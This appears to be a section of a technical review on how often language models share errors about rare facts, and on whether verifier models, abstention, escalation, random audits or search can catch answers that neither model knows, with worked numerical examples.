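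But accurate models make few errors, so their overlap would be low by chance. At roughly these models' error rates, independent errors would produce overlaps of about 4% and 7%, if the team calculated overlap the same way as Alansari and Luqman. The observed figures then correspond to error correlations of a little over 0.2. On the same scale, the three leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues would have an overlap of about 42%. Errors were therefore correlated in both studies, but not equally strongly. Peng and colleagues also gave the models the text to be judged, so most of these errors are errors of reading and interpretation, and models that make different reading errors may still lack the same rare facts.

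### When a favorite letter looks like shared ignorance

Errors can coincide for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together. Strong models do better on most questions, which makes some grouping inevitable, so Ali looked for patterns that differences in overall skill could not explain. Questions that all require the same missing knowledge would produce such a pattern.

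The strongest pattern came from the position of the right answer. Ali rotated the options so that the right answer to each question appeared under every letter in turn. If the pattern reflected missing knowledge, it should have stayed tied to the same questions after rotation. Instead, in the three rotated versions, its correlation with the position of the right answer was 0.60 to 0.64, and its correlation with the question itself was between −0.06 and 0.16.

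One small model, Llama 3.2 1B, caused most of the excess. It chose "A" in 81% of its replies, so it often got questions right just because the answer was "A". Without it, a smaller excess remained. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the answer in each of the four positions, which a model that always guesses the same letter can't do. The remaining excess was barely significant and depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates, one of which was Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

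Letter preferences could also inflate the figures that Kim and colleagues report. Suppose two models don't know an answer, and each guesses "A" half the time and splits its other guesses evenly among the remaining three letters. When "A" is wrong and both models miss the question, they choose the same option 44% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Ding found letter preferences in stronger models too, so the problem is not limited to very small ones.

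However, Ali does not show that different models lack different facts. The analysis sets aside the main form of joint failure, which is that all models tend to fail on the same hard questions. It also records only whether each answer was right, so it can't measure whether models give the same wrong answer. And it could miss moderate effects. In simulations, it detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time.

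### From listed options to names and dates

Most of the evidence on shared wrong answers comes from multiple-choice questions, where there are few ways to be wrong. Suppose two models err independently and each gives wrong answer i with probability qᵢ. The chance that they match is

P(same answer, given that both are wrong) = Σ qᵢ²,

where the sum runs over all wrong answers. If these are equally likely, the chance is 33% for three wrong options, 11% for nine, and about 0.3% for the 364 wrong birthdays. If each model instead gives a plausible default 60% of the time, such as the capital city for someone's birthplace, the chance is at least 36% however many other answers are possible.

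The 42% and 60% that Kim and colleagues found therefore shouldn't be applied directly to open questions. Listed options help a model that partly knows a fact find the right answer, so two models fail together less often. But the options also limit the wrong answers to a few that someone wrote to be tempting, so models that do fail together are more likely to match. On open questions about rare facts, two models should fail together more often but give the same wrong answer less often, at least for dates, numbers and surnames. The difference should be smaller for nationalities and professions, where default answers are common, and for falsehoods that both models learned from the same source.

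The closest direct measurement comes from Tan and colleagues, who found a 9.6% overlap in self-consistent errors on short questions that were not specifically about rare facts. *HalluScore* includes human labels for 17 models' written answers, many of them about obscure facts. A researcher could use those answers to count how often two models gave the same false name or date, which Alansari and Luqman do not report.

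### The shared-error floor

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) combines joint failure and shared wrong answers in one formula. In the study, each model on a panel answers a question once without seeing the others' answers, and the most common answer becomes the panel's verdict. The shared-error floor is the share of questions on which all the models give the same wrong answer. No rule based only on agreement can catch these errors, because the models agree unanimously.

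The formula uses the average accuracy a, the error correlation ρ, the number of models M and the shared-misconception rate s. The last is the probability that a model, when it is wrong, gives the one false answer that attracts the other models too. Each question has its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread produces the correlation ρ. With k = 1/ρ − 1,

floor = s^M · ∏ ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j),

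where the product runs over j from 0 to M − 1. The product is the probability that all the models are wrong, and s^M is the probability that they then all give the common false answer.

Liu tested four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Predictions based on a more detailed profile of wrong answers came within about 0.9 percentage points of the observed floor on average. The table gives observed results for four of the seven tests.

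| Test | Kind of answer | Most common answer right | Same wrong answer from all four | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Free | 96% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Number | 43% | 0% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Four options | 37% | 3.0% | 77% |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 46% | 14.3% | 70% |

The AIME result is encouraging for open questions because the four models never all gave the same wrong number, even though their most common answer was usually wrong. But AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, and calculation errors may vary more than guesses about a person's birthplace.

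MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge, had the highest floor. Common misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key are more likely causes than Liu's explanation, which is that listing ten options forces wrong answers to coincide. The number of options can't be the main cause, because adding options makes chance matches less likely. Four wrong models that choose at random would all match 3.7% of the time with four options and 0.14% of the time with ten. The accuracies on MMLU-Pro and GPQA are also surprisingly low for such capable models, so grading problems may have affected both floors.

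For rare facts, the formula's most important assumption is that a model that errs is equally likely to give the common false answer on every question. An obscure birthday may have no common false answer, while every model that errs on a question about a well-known falsehood may give the same one. An average over both kinds of question hides this difference.

The next table shows the formula's results for models that are right on 30% of questions, with an error correlation of 0.2. In the "even pull" columns, s is 0.5 for every question. In the "uneven pull" columns, s is 1 for half the questions and 0 for the other half, so its average is still 0.5.

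| Models | All right | All give the same wrong answer, even pull | Unanimous answers that are wrong, even pull | All give the same wrong answer, uneven pull | Unanimous answers that are wrong, uneven pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 13% | 50% | 27% | 67% |
| 3 | 7% | 5% | 43% | 21% | 75% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% | 34% | 18% | 81% |

If models are equally likely to share a false answer on every question, each added model makes a unanimous answer more trustworthy. If they are more likely to share one on some questions than on others, unanimous answers become less trustworthy as models are added, because those questions make up a growing share of the ones on which all the models still agree.

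## Whether a verifier could abstain or escalate where neither model knows

A verifier that lacks the fact needed to check an answer can abstain, or escalate the question to a search tool or a person, instead of accepting or rejecting the answer. This requires some sign that the verifier lacks the fact. The system may also need a sign that the model being checked lacks it, depending on which questions should be escalated.

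### The four cases

For any question, each of the two models either knows the fact or doesn't.

| | Verifier knows | Verifier does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Checked model knows | Right answer that the verifier can confirm | Right answer that the verifier cannot confirm |
| Checked model does not know | False answer that the verifier can reject | Joint ignorance |

A verifier that escalates whenever it doesn't know the answer will escalate every case where neither model knows, and it needs no information about the checked model to do this. But it will also escalate correct answers that it can't confirm.

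To escalate only the questions where neither model knows the answer, the system also needs a signal of the checked model's ignorance, such as disagreement among its samples. Suppose the verifier always recognizes its own ignorance, and lacks the facts to check 350 of the other model's answers, of which 100 are right and 250 are wrong. If the system escalates all 350, it accepts no errors. Suppose instead that it escalates only those where the checked model's samples also disagree, which happens for 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and accepts the rest. It then escalates 175 + 20 = 195 answers but accepts 75 errors. Avoiding 155 escalations is worth accepting 75 errors only if an error is less than about twice as bad as an escalation.

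The same grid applies when a person checks the answer. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for verifying answers about food science, classifies information by whether the system has retrieved it and whether the user already knows it. The tool gives no cue about relevant information that the system has not retrieved and the user does not know.

The four cases are a simplification, because a model can also guess correctly or fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. A verifier that has learned a falsehood doesn't know the fact either, but it will probably be confident and so won't escalate.

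### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 600 of them right, and a verifier checks them. The verifier knows the facts behind 500 of the right answers and 150 of the wrong ones, and judges all 650 correctly. That leaves 100 right answers it can't confirm and 250 wrong answers where neither model knows the fact. The verifier recognizes its ignorance in 60% of these 350 cases and escalates them. It accepts 70% of the remaining 140 answers and rejects 30%, at the same rates whether they are right or wrong.

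| Verifier's state and decision | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows, accepts | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Knows, rejects | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Ignorant and notices, escalates | 60 | 150 | 210 |
| Ignorant but does not notice, accepts | 28 | 70 | 98 |
| Ignorant but does not notice, rejects | 12 | 30 | 42 |

The verifier accepts 598 answers, of which 70, or 11.7%, are wrong. Without a verifier, 40% would be wrong. All 70 accepted errors come from joint ignorance, and their number is

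accepted errors = J · (1 − n) · a,

where J is the number of cases of joint ignorance, n the share of them that the verifier notices, and a the share it accepts when it doesn't notice.

If the verifier notices its ignorance in only 20% of cases where neither model knows the fact, but still in 60% of cases where only the checked model knows it, it accepts 668 answers, 140 of them wrong (21%). One reason to expect such a difference is that a question with a plausible default answer can mislead both models, which makes the verifier least likely to notice its ignorance when the checked model is wrong.

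No study described here directly measures how often a verifier notices that it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis's test gives a rough idea by measuring how often a model declines, or answers only in part, when it doesn't get a question right. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so for 74% of those questions and Claude Fable 5.1 for about 27%. But these models were answering the questions themselves, and a verifier that sees a plausible answer may be less likely to notice that it doesn't know.

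*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on questions without supporting documents. One of them, Phi, declined 95% of the questions in HotpotQA and 67% of those in Natural Questions. It may have been able to answer some of the questions it declined, so these rates don't measure how often it recognized its own ignorance. When the models did answer, their stated confidence averaged 91.4 out of 100. If a verifier behaves the same way, its stated confidence will reveal little of the ignorance it failed to notice when deciding whether to answer.

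The acceptance rate is also uncertain. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, had Qwen3.5-9B judge short factual answers from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without showing it the right answers. At its default threshold, it accepted 70–80% of the answers, including many wrong ones. That figure includes answers the judge knew to be right, so its acceptance rate for facts it doesn't know could be quite different. If the rate were 30%, the verifier in the example would accept 30 errors among 542 answers, or 5.5%.

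### Calling the verifier only when the checked model is uncertain

Calling a second model for every answer is expensive. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, developed a method that calls it for only some of them. They first trained a neural network on the agreement between a model's samples, to estimate how well any method based on this agreement could detect errors. The best existing methods were already close to that limit, so further improvement had to come from elsewhere. Their method has three steps:

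1. Sample ten answers from the checked model. A smaller model scores how strongly each answer implies each of the others, from 0 to 1. The distance is 1 minus the average score.
2. If the distance is below a threshold t₁, accept the answer. If it is above a higher threshold t*, flag the answer as a hallucination.
3. If the distance is between the two, sample ten answers to the same question from the verifier. Flag the checked model's answer if the average distance between the two sets of answers is above a third threshold, t₂.

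The developer decides what share p of the questions may reach the third step. Together, p and t₁ determine t*. In the experiments, the team chose the thresholds using 400 questions with known answers.

The team tested 20 pairings of five models, none newer than Llama 3. The table shows results with Llama 3 70B as the verifier, averaged over the models it checked.

| | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
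|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain in AUROC | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Questions sent to the verifier for 70% of that gain | 48.5% | 43% | 39.5% |
| Questions sent to the verifier for 95% of that gain | 86.5% | 78.5% | 72% |

The gains are substantial, but the paper's phrase "very low computational cost" overstates the savings. Keeping 95% of the gain saves only 13.5–28% of verifier calls. Sampling from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about ten times as much computation as sampling from a 7-billion-parameter one, so sending 72% of questions to the larger model adds about 7.2 times the original computation. Weaker verifiers used less computation and also helped, but they worked best when the system called them for an intermediate share of questions.

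Because the system checks only moderately consistent answers, it misses self-consistent errors. Ten identical false answers have a distance close to zero, so the system accepts them in the second step and never calls the verifier. In the earlier example of a model that gets 300 of 1,000 questions right and repeats 20% of its errors, 34% of the unanimous answers are wrong, and this system would accept them all unchecked. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent answer is likely but not guaranteed to be right. Tan and colleagues found that a second model helps detect self-consistent errors.

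A developer can avoid the problem without changing the method by setting t₁ to zero. The verifier then checks every consistent answer, and the system saves calls by escalating the answers that vary most without consulting the verifier. This is probably a better use of the budget for rare facts.

The method also helps when neither model knows the answer, because the verifier answers the question itself instead of judging a proposed answer. If both models guess, a mismatch between their answers can expose the error even if the verifier fails to detect that it doesn't know.

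In the worked example, suppose each model gives one answer and the verifier never guesses right when it doesn't know the answer. If the verifier gives the same wrong answer as the checked model in 10% of the 250 cases where neither knows the answer, the system accepts 500 right answers and 25 wrong ones, an error rate of 4.8%. But it flags the other 475 answers, including 100 right ones, and can't distinguish those the verifier knows to be false from the rest. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 28% of the 250 cases, the system accepts 70 wrong answers, as many as with the verifier that notices 60% of its ignorance.

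### Testing an answer against other models' objections

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed two ways of using several models to decide when to abstain. In Cooperate, other models comment on an answer, and a judge model uses the comments to accept or reject it. In Compete, other models write alternative answers, each with a supporting passage. The model being checked answers the question again after reading each passage, and abstains if its answer changes in most cases.

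The team compared these methods with 11 others on four tasks, using Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT. One of the two new methods gave the most reliable answers in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task. But this measure of reliability covers only the questions a model answers, so it favors methods that abstain often. The next table, calculated from the published scores, compares Compete with a threshold on agreement between samples, for ChatGPT on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

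| Method | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Declined but would have been right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 80% | 77% | 7% |
| Compete | 34% | 95% | 38% |

Compete eliminated nearly all the errors but also more than half the right answers. A passage arguing for a false answer can evidently make a model change its answer even when that answer was correct.

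Feng and colleagues also tested something close to joint ignorance by writing questions about elections held in 2023. A model can't answer these if its training data ends earlier, so the right response is always to abstain. Compete abstained most often on average, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that declines many questions a model can answer will also decline many that it can't. The Mistral model abstained less often on elections in Africa and Asia than on those elsewhere.

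The more useful result for escalation comes from combining abstention with search. If the model abstains, the system retrieves a document and repeats the question. If the model abstains again, the system treats the search as a failure. This procedure reduced the share of wrong answers by 21% to 57%.

### Escalating from one judge to another

A system can also escalate to another model without giving it any new evidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, which makes them cheap and fast. When the decision model's confidence was below a threshold, the system used a language model's verdict instead. The judges applied written criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts, and the researchers compared about 5,000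 verdicts with human ones.

Escalation improved accuracy very little. With inexpensive language models as the second judge, it gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the threshold on the same data they used to measure the gain. More expensive second judges did no better. Measured against the best single judge of either price class, they gained at most 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 for the inexpensive ones. The main benefit was lower cost, since on most of the nine test sets the system could match the best language model for less than half its price.

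The reason is clearest from the verdicts that the system does not escalate:

gain over the second judge = (kept verdicts only the first judge gets right − kept verdicts only the second gets right)/(all verdicts).

If the two judges make the same mistakes, both terms in the numerator are small. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors are debatable, because most of Jev's were on items where the human raters disagreed.

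These tasks mostly test judgment, so the results can't show how often two judges share an error about a rare fact. The formula still applies to facts. Jev's confidence was lower on its errors in most test sets, but that is useful only if the second judge is right where the first is unsure. A second language model that lacks the same fact can't settle the question, even if the first escalates it reliably.

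### What a supervisor can learn from text alone

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026), two theorems address the limits of checking a model by its text. The first considers a question that has an answer in one possible world but not in another, such as "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" If the study exists, an honest model should state its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should abstain. The paper calls a model honest if it gives the appropriate response with probability at least 1 − ε. A model whose response depends only on the question would have to give both responses with that probability, for a total of

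2 · (1 − ε),

which exceeds 1 whenever ε is below 0.5. No such model can be honest in both worlds.

The proof is valid but has little bearing on whether models can recognize their ignorance, because it assumes the model is identical in both worlds. If the study exists and the training data discusses it, training will produce different parameters. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that answers questions about studies it has learned about and abstains on the rest.

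The second theorem is about training. If a supervisor lacks the resources to check a plausible answer, it gives the same reward whether the answer is true or invented, so those rewards can't teach a model to give the answer when it is true and abstain when it isn't. A model could still learn when to abstain by training on questions the supervisor can check, then apply this to other questions. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) carried over to new questions in this way, though not reliably to new tasks.

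Mason and Anand extend the second result to a series of judges, each of which sees only what the previous one passes on. Adding judges doesn't help, because later judges can't recover information that earlier ones didn't pass on. They assume that none of the judges can verify the answer, as when none of them knows the fact. The result doesn't apply if the first judge only selects answers for another to examine in their original form, or if the system adds information, for example by escalating to search.

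The paper also measures how much checking improves accuracy when a system can check only some answers. Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered 200 questions. Half of the questions were unanswerable, and the right response to those was to abstain. The table compares ways of choosing which answers to check. The random row assumes that checking a wrong response always corrects it.

| How the system chooses answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
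|---|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Longest answers | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Token entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Without any checks, accuracy was 75.8%. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. On the same assumption as for the random row, about 59% of the answers selected by token entropy at the 10% level were wrong, compared with 24% of all answers. The models' stated confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, because they were more confident in invented answers than in true ones.

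Token entropy is a useful signal of the checked model's ignorance, with an AUROC of 0.757, but it misses answers that the model invents confidently. For citations the signal was reversed, because the models were more confident when inventing references than when recalling real ones. The unanswerable questions were about invented people and diseases, fabricated citations and future events. Ignorance of real but obscure facts may be harder to detect, since Fan and colleagues found that models abstain less often on obscure real items than on invented ones.

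### Raising the noticing rate or doing without it

The simplest way to make a verifier escalate more often is to require higher confidence before it accepts an answer, but Yue and Vance's results show that this also rejects right answers. They raised each judge's threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the answers. The Qwen judge's threshold was then above 98%, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving that answer a 96% probability of being right. Four judges accepted 54–92% of the right answers about the capitals of present-day states but only 13–45% of those about former states. A system that escalated every answer below such a threshold would send many right answers to search, including some the verifier could have judged correctly without it.

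Choosing a verifier with different training data also helps, by reducing the number of facts that neither model knows. If the verifier in the worked example knew 250 of the facts behind the wrong answers instead of 150, it would accept 42 errors instead of 70. Without the extra knowledge, it would have to notice 76% of the cases where neither model knows the fact, instead of 60%, to get the same reduction.

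But models from different developers may still lack the same knowledge, since facts that are rare in one large corpus tend to be rare in others. Yue and Vance found that when one of four judges from different developers rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Part of this overlap is chance, because strict judges reject so many answers, but a majority vote would still correct few of these mistakes. A verifier trained on a specialist archive might do better on the facts in that archive, though none of these studies tests one.

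Training the checked model on the verifier's grades, to avoid running both models, may transfer little of the verifier's knowledge. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance gave models 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for an answer it rejected. Even when the grader had the right answers, its knowledge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions. The trained models chose which questions to answer about as well as the untrained ones did by sampling 32 answers and abstaining when these disagreed. So if the verifier's main benefit is its knowledge of individual facts, the system has to consult the verifier when it answers.

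Random audits do not depend on a model noticing its own ignorance or another model's. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes them formally as checks that occur with probability q and cover up to B claims in an answer. If a person checks a random 10% of the 598 accepted answers in the worked example, they will find about 7 of the 70 errors. This removes few errors, but it is a good way to estimate how many there are, including those that both models make with full confidence. The estimate needs a large enough sample. With 60 audited answers, the expected number of errors is 7 if the verifier notices 60% of joint ignorance and 13 if it notices 20%, so chance could easily hide the difference. With 200 audited answers, the expected numbers are 23 and 42.

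A system can also search for evidence before accepting any answer. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested this with three small models judging claims based on Wikipedia, some of which the researchers had made false by changing a number or a name. They compared how often all three models accepted a false claim with how often this would happen if their errors were independent:

lift = (share of false claims that all three accept)/(p₁ · p₂ · p₃),

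where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares that each model accepts on its own. The lift was 3.13 for changed numbers and 18.13 for changed names. A higher lift does not necessarily mean more shared errors. If each model accepted 30% of false claims, a lift of 3.13 would mean that all three accepted 8.5%. If each accepted 10%, a lift of 18.13 would mean only 1.8%.

Escalating only when the models disagree can't catch a false claim that all three accept. When Zhou and Lin gave the same models a trusted reference for each claim, they found no false claim that all three accepted. This is a best case, since the researchers already had the right evidence. With references from an ordinary keyword search, the system still accepted fewer false claims, but also fewer true ones.

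Searching before every acceptance would take 808 searches in the worked example, one for each of the 598 accepted answers and 210 escalated ones. Escalating only when the verifier notices its ignorance would take 210. To reduce searching, Zhou and Lin first test a group of judges on claims known to be false, and search before acceptance only if the judges share too many errors. In one test where the judges did not, skipping the search for about 28% of the claims raised the share of false claims accepted by only 0.4 percentage points.

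Software can also escalate when information needed for a check is missing, without relying on a model to report its own ignorance. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) proposes escalating a rule that an AI agent must follow if the record of the agent's actions lacks the information needed to check it. Models could not reliably report which rules a program could check, and repeated sampling did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.48. For factual questions, a developer could have the software escalate when a search finds no document that mentions both the entity and the proposed answer.

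### What search adds when documents are scarce

Giving a verifier evidence usually helps more than switching to a better model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges with and without evidence using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag. The best judge without evidence scored 0.587, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the worst judge with evidence scored 0.775.

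Search is useful for rare facts because a model may need to be trained on a fact many times before it can recall it, but can answer from a single page that contains it. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models gave more accurate long English answers about little-known entities when they were given search results and linked pages from Wikipedia. Without search, even GPT-5's factuality score was 0.50–0.63 for little-known entities, compared with 0.74–0.88 for well-known ones.

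*Think Before You Link* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, matching a name to the right entity. For an 8-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering, search improved results by 3.8% overall but by 18.8% for entities with little structured information in Wikidata. Failed searches still accounted for 72% of the remaining errors.

Search also works less well for obscure entities. In the visual question-answering tests of *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), a system with retrieval correctly answered 74.3% of questions about entities with more than 10,000 monthly page views but only 41.2% of those about entities with fewer than 100. People examined 1,200 failures and found that the entity was missing from the document collection in 26%, and that the system failed to find an available document in another 12%.

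The second kind of failure is partly due to the search method. Dense retrievers, which compare numerical representations of questions and documents, also learn common entities better than rare ones. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that these retrievers do much worse than BM25, a standard keyword method, on simple questions about entities. One reason, according to *RPDR* (2026), is that when rare people's names differ only slightly, a dense retriever may match a common first name such as "John" and return a document about the wrong person. Keyword search or a search for the full name could find some of the documents that dense retrievers miss, but only if the collection contains them.

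When a search finds nothing useful, the verifier again has to recognize that it doesn't know, and current systems do this poorly. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second AVeriTeC fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier research in which large models given insufficient text tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining. Those models were also often right without sufficient text because they remembered the answer, but they can rely on memory much less for rare facts.

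In the worked example, suppose search settles 60% of the 210 escalated items, so the verifier correctly accepts another 36 right answers and rejects 90 wrong ones. That leaves 24 right answers and 60 wrong ones without evidence. If the system abstains on all of these, it accepts 634 answers in total, of which 70, or 11%, are wrong. If the verifier instead accepts 70% of the answers without evidence, the system accepts about 693 in total, of which 112, or 16%, are wrong, which is a higher error rate than before the search.

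How much search helps therefore depends on why the models lack the fact. If a filter removed the only page that states it from the training data, but a search engine still lists that page, search can solve the problem. If the fact exists only on paper in an archive, the system has to abstain or ask a person. If the only available page is wrong, search may return the same error that both models learned from it. The verifier would then have a source for the false answer and no reason to escalate.
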